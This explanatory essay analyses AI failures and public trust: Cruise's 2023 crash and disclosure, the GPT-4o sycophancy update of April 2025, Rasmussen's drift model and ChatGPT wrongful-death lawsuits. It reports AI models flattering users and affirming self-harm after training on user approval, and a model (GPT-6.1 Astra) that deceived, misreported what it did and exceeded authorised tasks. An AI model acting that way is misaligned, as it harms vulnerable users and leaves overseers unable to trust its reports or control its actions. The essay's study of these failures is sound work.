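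Other observers question whether the reporting is complete. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo had not reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles a six-car crash in January 2025 that damaged one of its cars and killed a person in another vehicle. The omission does not imply that the Waymo was at fault, but it makes the state's records a poor basis for comparison. However, an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars.

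None of these figures includes the stoppages. If an ambulance waits 40 minutes behind a robotaxi, the delay doesn't appear in a table of injury crashes, even if it harms the patient. Waymo may well be much safer than human drivers on an average day and more dangerous on the day of an earthquake, but an average over millions of ordinary miles can hardly show how it performs in an earthquake. Comparing these risks would require data on where the cars stop and for how long. Waymo reports these data to the Public Utilities Commission but, as Hatlestad points out, has redacted them from the public version as confidential.

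## Cruise in 2023, and how distrust spreads

In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was a serious rival to Waymo, running driverless taxis on the same San Francisco streets. That October, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, and GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept growing, which makes the case a useful test of how far distrust of one AI system spreads to others.

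### The city's warning

On 7 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission held a hearing on driverless cars and emergency crews. It was about to vote on whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for rides at any hour. In their slides for the hearing, San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials reported almost 600 incidents since driverless service began, and thought the true number was probably much higher (City & County of San Francisco, *CPUC Status Conference*, 2023). The fire department had logged about 50 written reports that year. Cars had held up fire engines on their way to emergencies, obstructed fire stations, driven into areas where crews were working, and hit or nearly hit people or equipment.

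The city government did not know how often the cars stopped unexpectedly. The companies did not disclose the number, and the state collected no data on such incidents and set no standards to limit them. Waymo told the hearing that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco. City officials replied that the training did not address the problems their crews were having. They asked the commission for what was in effect a staged rollout, in which it would measure each company's performance and let its fleet grow in steps if the results were good.

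The slides also listed situations in which the cars would have to obey traffic officers quickly, including "traffic signal outages". According to the slides, an officer directing traffic cannot safely leave the junction to talk to a remote adviser about one car. The slides came more than two years before the blackout that stranded Waymo's fleet, and they strengthen the case that Waymo could have foreseen that failure.

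Three days after the hearing, the commission approved paid service at all hours for both companies. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Most of the city's complaints were about cars that failed to move, but in October a Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still.

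### The crash of 2 October

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise car stood at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together what followed from two documents that Cruise released in January 2024: a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against her signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would be out of its path before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

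| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan meet, but it has no step that checks for a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
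| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent found that braking at the moment she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. That is plausible, because a car travelling at 18.4 mph covers 27 feet a second, and to stop within 21.5 feet it has to brake at about 0.5 times the acceleration of gravity, or 0.7 times if the brakes take a fifth of a second to respond. An ordinary car can do that on a dry road. Few human drivers could have reacted in time, but some would already have slowed down on seeing a pedestrian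 stuck in the next lane.

The dragging had a different cause. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from Exponent's report: the software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The software classified the crash as a side impact, after which it can make sense to clear the lane, so the car began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stop described earlier. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. A safeguard against mechanical trouble finally ended the manoeuvre. Her body resisted the car's movement, a wheel spun, and the software switched to a degraded mode that stopped the car. Without this safeguard, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

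The remote assistants connected about three seconds after the car had started to move again. Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), points out that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board. Requests for confirmation jammed Waymo's fleet during the San Francisco blackout. But collisions with pedestrians are rare and independent of one another, so requests after them would rarely form a queue, and a wrong movement after a collision can kill someone. A company can therefore sensibly drop the check at a dark traffic light and still require it after a crash.

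Koopman suspects that bad publicity about stranded cars encouraged Cruise's designers to get its cars moving quickly. In August 2023, a long line of Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach district. But the recall filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, covers software going back to October 2021, so the fault was probably older than the 2023 criticism.

A hazard analysis did not need to predict the unusual sequence of events, which Cruise employees called an "insane hypothetical". A team using System-Theoretic Process Analysis would list "the car moves while a person is underneath" as an unsafe action, then look for ways it could happen. One obvious cause is poor sensor coverage under the car. Exponent found no failed hardware or software, which fits Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control.

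### What Cruise told the authorities

The remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, saw the woman on the car's bonnet and heard the bumps. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did within two minutes. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco rated it a minor collision. Contractors who later reached the scene noticed blood on the ground and saw that the car had moved after the impact. Two hours after the crash, Cruise raised the rating to the highest level of severity and opened an online "war room".

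The company had a written plan for such emergencies, but staff found it too much work to follow. They focused on the news coverage instead, because early stories left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise for the whole accident. At 3:45 a.m., a message in the war room made clear that the car had driven on with the woman under it.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. The staff who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging, because they assumed that officials would see it and ask. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video. The investigators could not establish which video the DMV saw, and the DMV maintains that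 it learned of the dragging from another agency.

Some evidence supports Cruise's claim that it did not mean to hide anything. NHTSA received the full video within hours, and the city's police, fire and transport agencies watched it and discussed the dragging with Cruise the same day. The written record is harder to excuse. Cruise's required one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both omitted the dragging. A paralegal drafted the first with little supervision, but Koopman notes that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had both approved a draft account that left out the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise, in early communication with some regulators, described only how the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began, and its leaders believed they were not obliged to tell the press more.

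SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reported the conclusion of the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had not intentionally deceived anyone. The lawyers had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not interview any of the officials who said Cruise had misled them. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) also points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is stronger evidence than the finding of a law firm Cruise had hired.

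Even if Cruise did not intend to hide anything, a video played over a bad connection was a poor way to report the most important fact about the crash. Cruise could have said in one sentence that the car stopped and then drove on with the woman underneath.

### Why Cruise collapsed

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless cars everywhere. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise acknowledged that the software's response after a collision could increase the risk of injury. The recall covered 950 driving systems, all of which had the defect. The chief executive resigned, eleven employees who had been involved in briefing the authorities left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, in addition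 to those by NHTSA and the utilities commission.

In 2024, the utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise paid $500,000 to settle with prosecutors. The total, about $2.1 million, was about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise since buying it in 2016, and far less than the cost of losing permission to operate.

The effect of the crash is hard to separate from the effect of how Cruise reported it. Koopman considers the reporting arguably the main reason operations had to stop, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The timing fits this view. The DMV knew on 3 October that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian but let the company keep driving, and it suspended the permits only after it had found out about the dragging and seen the full video. But the dragging was also the most alarming thing the car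 had done, so the DMV might have acted on it even if Cruise had announced it at once. The suspension order said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. If Cruise had disclosed the dragging promptly, a limited restriction such as August's request to halve the fleet would have been more likely. Cruise could also have gained some credit by voluntarily stopping its cars on 3 October, as Koopman recommends, but its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event and kept the fleet running.

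GM's exit is a separate matter. It came 14 months after the crash, when Cruise was already back on some roads in other states with human safety drivers. GM said that a robotaxi business would take too much time and money to build, and that competition was growing. That explanation is believable, because Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident. The suspension made GM's position worse, since Cruise lost a year while Waymo expanded. Outsiders can't tell how much this influenced GM's board. Smith had already noticed that the Quinn Emanuel report, though detailed about Cruise, left out GM's internal discussions.

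On this evidence, the crash and the poor disclosure together ended Cruise's service in California, but the company itself closed for financial reasons. A richer or more patient owner might have kept it going.

### How people generalise from one failure

Cruise's troubles might have made people distrust every driverless car, or even AI in general. The most thorough experiments on this kind of spread are in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, people read a news story about a mistake in calculating welfare benefits. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half read that a person had. Everyone then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would get the same kind of decision wrong in a different state.

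| Decision | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social Security | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud | 202 with a technical background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to poor families | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |

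The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. An effect size of 0.35 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The difference is modest, but it appeared in every study, including the one with technical experts.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to how people think about groups. Participants saw algorithms as much more alike than people are (5.60 against 4.46 on a similar scale), and this perception accounted statistically for most of the gap. Knowing more about AI made no difference. But when participants read that different states' algorithms had very little in common, they rated another algorithm (4.64) almost the same as another person (4.45). The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final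 decision with the algorithm's help.

A weakness of these results is that everyone in the comparisons between algorithms and people read about a failure, so there was no control group to show what participants would have expected without one. Some may already have thought algorithms less reliable than people. The unemployment study reduced this problem by telling everyone that 35 to 40% of such calculations are wrong. The finding about dissimilar algorithms also helps, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants were told that the systems had little in common. But telling them this comes close to telling them how to answer.

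After reading about an algorithm's failure, people said they were less willing to apply for benefits that another algorithm would calculate, though on average most still leaned towards applying or were close to neutral. In a study of police departments that used AI to prevent child abuse, trust in a second department averaged 2.52 out of 7 after an algorithm's failure and 4.02 after a person's. These results come from short online surveys, so they cannot show whether the distrust lasts or how people would act if they needed the benefits.

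The generalisation is sometimes justified. Someone who distrusted all Cruise cars after October 2023 was right, because all 950 recalled systems had the same defect. Distrusting Waymo too required further evidence, because its software was different. As more products rely on the same few models, the assumption that AI systems share faults will more often be correct.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested reactions to immoral behaviour instead of miscalculation, with mixed results. In its first experiment, one assistant's bad conduct lowered people's opinions of the whole group, but no more for chatbots than for human assistants. In the second, where the wrongdoer had a name, the damage spread to other AI systems but not to other humans. Earlier studies that Longoni and colleagues review found that people blame a brand less when an algorithm causes the harm, and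 that they consider harm to pedestrians more permissible from an automated vehicle than from a human driver. Those studies are compatible with Longoni and colleagues' own findings, because someone can blame a machine less and still expect the next one to fail.

The kind of mistake matters too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) summarises experiments in which people drew overly broad conclusions when AI failed at something humans find easy. The Cruise crash fits that description. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

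Surveys suggest that the crash had little lasting effect on national opinion. Each year the American Automobile Association asks drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. The share who were afraid had risen from 55% to 68% by early 2023, months before the crash. It was 66% in early 2024 and 61% a year later. The crash may have slowed a decline in fear, and opinion in San Francisco may have moved differently. But the surveys don't show the large rise in fear that a simple reading of the experiments would predict.

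### Amplification, and where it stopped

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a theory, the social amplification of risk, to explain why some accidents have consequences far beyond their direct harm. News of an event passes through people such as journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends, who each strengthen or weaken parts of the message. Four features of the information matter most: how much of it there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. The public's response then causes secondary effects, such as new rules, lawsuits and lost sales, which can spread from the victims to the company, its industry and other technologies. The standard example is Three Mile Island, where the accident killed nobody outright but did lasting damage to the nuclear industry. The process can also work in reverse, so that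 the public gives too little attention to a serious danger.

Most of this fits Cruise. The dragging was dramatic, and a driverless car that could not detect the person underneath it was a powerful symbol of what people feared about the technology. Cruise created the dispute by insisting that the Nissan was at fault and leaving out the dragging, so the dragging came out later, from others, as a revelation. In the theory's terms, Cruise was one of the stations that amplified the risk. One woman's injury led to the company losing its permits, cutting hundreds of jobs and facing a federal criminal case.

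The effects were largely confined to Cruise, however. Waymo kept its permits in San Francisco, and California later placed limits on it because of how its own cars behaved. A likely reason is that California issues permits to each company separately, so the DMV could punish Cruise without deciding whether driverless cars in general were safe. The recall also identified a particular part of Cruise's software. Passengers in San Francisco could try Waymo for themselves, whereas Longoni's participants knew only that the second system was an algorithm.

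The theory fits this outcome, but it would have fit an industry-wide ban equally well, so Cruise is a weak test of it. A proper test would require the theory to predict which accidents' effects will spread, and how far. The word "amplification" can also mislead by suggesting that the public overreacts. In this case the reaction led to a recall over a dangerous defect that had been on the road for up to two years.

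### The Hindenburg comparison

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, fears that a single disaster could do to AI what the Hindenburg did to airships. The Hindenburg burst into flames while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people, and film of the fire was shown around the world. "A similar moment is a real risk for AI", he told *The Guardian* in 2026, as quoted in Futurism's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. Wooldridge blames commercial pressure to release promising technology before anyone has tested it thoroughly. His examples of possible disasters include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that brings down a major company.

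Cruise's case shows only that an AI industry can survive a moderate shock, and Wooldridge is worried about something much larger. The scandal destroyed a leading robotaxi company, but the business kept growing, and Waymo's recall in June 2026 covered about four times as many vehicles as Cruise's. The shock was moderate in that the woman in San Francisco survived, no public film showed her being dragged, and the defect affected one company.

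The airship comparison has limits. Airships did one job, and airplanes could soon do it instead, since Pan American began regular transatlantic passenger flights in 1939. Passengers could also easily understand the danger of hydrogen, which had caused disasters before the Hindenburg. AI has many uses, and people who stopped trusting driverless cars would not necessarily give up chatbots or medical software. A disaster would be more likely to end one use of AI, especially one with a good substitute, than the whole technology. Robotaxis are more vulnerable to this than most AI products because human drivers can still do the work.

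A fault in a model that many products share would come closer to Wooldridge's scenario, because the public would then be right to suspect all of them. A serious failure at Waymo would also threaten trust in robotaxis more than Cruise's did. When Cruise stopped, passengers and officials could see Waymo as evidence that another company's cars were safer. Waymo now leads the American market, so they would have less experience of any alternative.

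## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: fast release and a failure the tests missed

By April 2025 about 500 million people a week were using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, so a fault in its model could reach far more people than a fault in any robotaxi fleet. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to the model, GPT-4o, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behavior, which researchers call sycophancy, as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release began.

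OpenAI found that the faulty version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an exchange reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. This was silent degradation, because ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

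### How approval became a training target

The main evidence about what happened inside OpenAI is two explanations that the company itself published. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with much more detail. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the first "relatively thin" but likened the second to a good post-mortem, the report that engineers write after an outage.

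OpenAI starts with a base model and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

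An invented example shows how this can happen. A man asks ChatGPT whether he should put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. The flattering answer scores higher once user ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total, and at 50% it leads by 0.70 to 0.60.

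Suppose that the share starts at 10% and that engineers make three changes, each of which adds ten points. Anyone who tests one change alone sees a share of 20% and no harm. All three together raise it to 40%, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI gives a similar account of the April update. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have led the model to flatter users.

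### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release, and its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused on harm that malicious users might do, with some tests of answers about suicide and health. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

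OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and in the trial it judged the model by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in such a trial because it flattered them. This resembles a common-cause failure, since the same weakness affected both the product and one of the main checks on it.

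The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

That decision looks worse in hindsight than it did then. Testers may often find a new version odd at first, and a company that blocked every such release would lose many improvements. But OpenAI could have asked the testers what was bothering them, written a test for it and delayed the launch by a few days. The failure was foreseeable by the standard used for the robotaxis, because OpenAI already knew about the risk and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

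OpenAI responded quickly to the failure its tests had missed. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Applying a quick partial fix while a full one is under way is good resilience practice. OpenAI also explained its failure sooner and more fully than Waymo or Cruise explained theirs.

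However, the rollback could only restore the previous version, which had problems too. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites *Rolling Stone* reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse.

### What a staged rollout can detect

OpenAI's staged rollout had only two stages. The first was the A/B test, and the second was everybody, which took about a day.

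Small trials often miss rare harms. Suppose that a harm occurs on average once in 100,000 sessions and that sessions are independent. A trial of 10,000 sessions then has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 9.5%, of including at least one case. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users has one session, the same harm occurs about 5,000 times a week.

| Sessions | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
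|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 5 million | 50 | Almost certain |
| 500 million | 5,000 | Almost certain |

A trial with no bad cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. If *n* sessions produce no bad cases, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 such sessions, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 150,000 bad cases in 500 million sessions.

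These figures assume that somebody recognises every case. If users report only one case in ten, the company needs about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of receiving a single report. Because the old version also causes some harm, the company has to find out whether the new one is worse. If an update doubles the rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000, two groups of 500,000 sessions will average 5 cases and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5 million sessions in each group, the averages are 50 and 100, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce.

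A middle stage would therefore help a great deal. If a company with 500 million sessions a week gave an update to 1% of them for one week, it would have 5 million sessions to study. A failure that would cause 5,000 cases in a full release would cause about 50. The drawback is that everyone else would get the update, including its improvements, a week later.

A larger trial would probably not have caught the sycophancy in the April update. It was so common that it became clear two days after the full release, so even a small trial must have contained many examples, but nobody was counting them. Adding users to a trial helps detect rare harms, but only if the company measures those harms.

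Some harms also take months to develop, and a one-week trial cannot reveal them, however many people take part. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to improve its other evaluations and its A/B tests. It planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it also said it would announce small updates and list their known limitations.

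The most demanding promise was to block a launch based on people's impressions even when the measurements look good. Whoever delays a release for that reason has to justify a definite loss with an impression that may be wrong.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offers an explanation of why such decisions tend to go one way. Rasmussen had studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. He pictures an organisation moving in a space with three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it fails financially, and if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can accept. The third is the boundary of safe performance.

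Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures push the organisation towards the third boundary. People vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas, and they discover shortcuts as they do. The two pressures favour the shortcuts that save money or effort, so the organisation gradually drifts towards an accident without anyone deciding to be less safe.

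People rarely notice this drift, because a well-designed system has several layers of defence. If someone skips one check, nothing happens as long as the others hold, so the shortcut seems harmless, but another department may have weakened one of the others. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for its design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew had each tried to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. He argues that preventing the final error would probably only have postponed the accident until something else set it off.

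In his view, wider safety margins do not solve the problem, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. The most promising remedy is to make the boundary visible and let people learn to handle work close to it.

The GPT-4o update fits this account in one important respect. OpenAI had measured how much users liked the new version but not how sycophantic it was, so its measurements showed the benefit of launching but not the danger. A sycophancy test makes that boundary visible. Rasmussen also warned that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas American regulators, by an estimate he cites, typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules.

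The model's weakness is that almost any accident can be made to fit it afterwards, because every organisation has budgets and busy staff. A fair test needs evidence that competition shortened safety work, and should include cases where a company held back despite the pressure.

### Did competition shorten the checks?

The most specific claim concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, not the update a year later. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes complaints filed in November 2025, which allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. According to the complaints, chief executive Sam Altman learned that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered OpenAI to launch a day earlier. They also say that OpenAI's own preparedness team later admitted the process had been "squeezed".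 If true, this is a clear example of Rasmussen's cost pressure, but it is one side's account in a lawsuit.

The April update shows less sign of haste. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a rival or a shortened schedule. OpenAI says it completed its usual tests and trusted them too much, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for sycophancy.

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change as a way to avoid slowing down. This supports the idea that competition weakens safety commitments. The change differs somewhat from the drift Rasmussen described, because Anthropic changed a published rule openly and outsiders could object. It also doesn't show that the company released any particular model too early.

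The best counter-example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

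OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong commercial reasons to launch it, which shows that competition does not always decide a release. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, a pace that *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls "breakneck". Its annual developer conference was a day away. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI announced the cancellation, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports.

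OpenAI also faced scrutiny over safety, which pushed against the commercial pressure. Its agents had broken into outside systems that summer, the company had paused some of its training, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI was days away. Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. In Rasmussen's terms, this scrutiny was a counter-pressure like a safety campaign, and its effect may fade when public attention moves elsewhere.

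The delay was also short. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The article covers OpenAI's claims about quality and cost but gives no scores on the two evaluations in which GPT-6.1 had done badly, so it does not show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or mainly needed a product to sell.

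The shelving is some evidence that the 2025 reforms took hold, since OpenAI treated dishonest behaviour as a reason not to launch, as it had promised. It doesn't test the more demanding promise, because in 2026 the company had measurements showing that the model was worse, whereas in 2025 it had only some testers' impressions. The contrast supports Rasmussen's advice, because OpenAI respected a boundary it could see.

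### The lawsuits

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. OpenAI contests these allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in 2025 and said the chatbot had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

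By June 2026, a coordinated proceeding in California included at least 18 related cases. That month, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. Her complaint alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children.

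Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. His family says that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, started answering them after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and in May 2025 recommended a combination that killed him. OpenAI replied that the version he used is no longer available and that ChatGPT does not replace medical care.

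Some of the alleged victims had no part in the conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate and his have sued separately, both claiming that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. If they are right, the harm spread directly from a user to another person. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because the other case was already before a state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused on 13 April 2026, because the cause of Adams's death and the cause of Soelberg's suicide are separate questions. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

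Nelson, Carrier, Adams and Soelberg all died after OpenAI rolled back the April update, which had been fully live for only a few days. Their families' complaints concern the design of GPT-4o, including the version that OpenAI restored as the safer one. If the allegations are true, the rollback removed an acute fault but left a more dangerous one in place.

The number of lawsuits cannot show how often ChatGPT causes harm. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it about their plans. ChatGPT may have dissuaded others, who have no reason to sue. The conversations are better evidence in an individual case, because a court can read what the chatbot wrote and see when it wrote it.

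OpenAI's claim that such use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with its own account of the April update, which listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns. The company also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That gives it some defence for 2024, but a weaker one for anything that happened after it published the account. Even if the harm was foreseeable, the families must still prove that the chatbot caused a particular death.

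In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules firmly forbid the model to reproduce copyrighted text, while the guidance on medical advice has lower authority. They argue that prescription advice needed the same hard limit. A hard limit does not depend on the model's judgement in a long conversation, where sycophancy does most damage. But it would also block harmless answers, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

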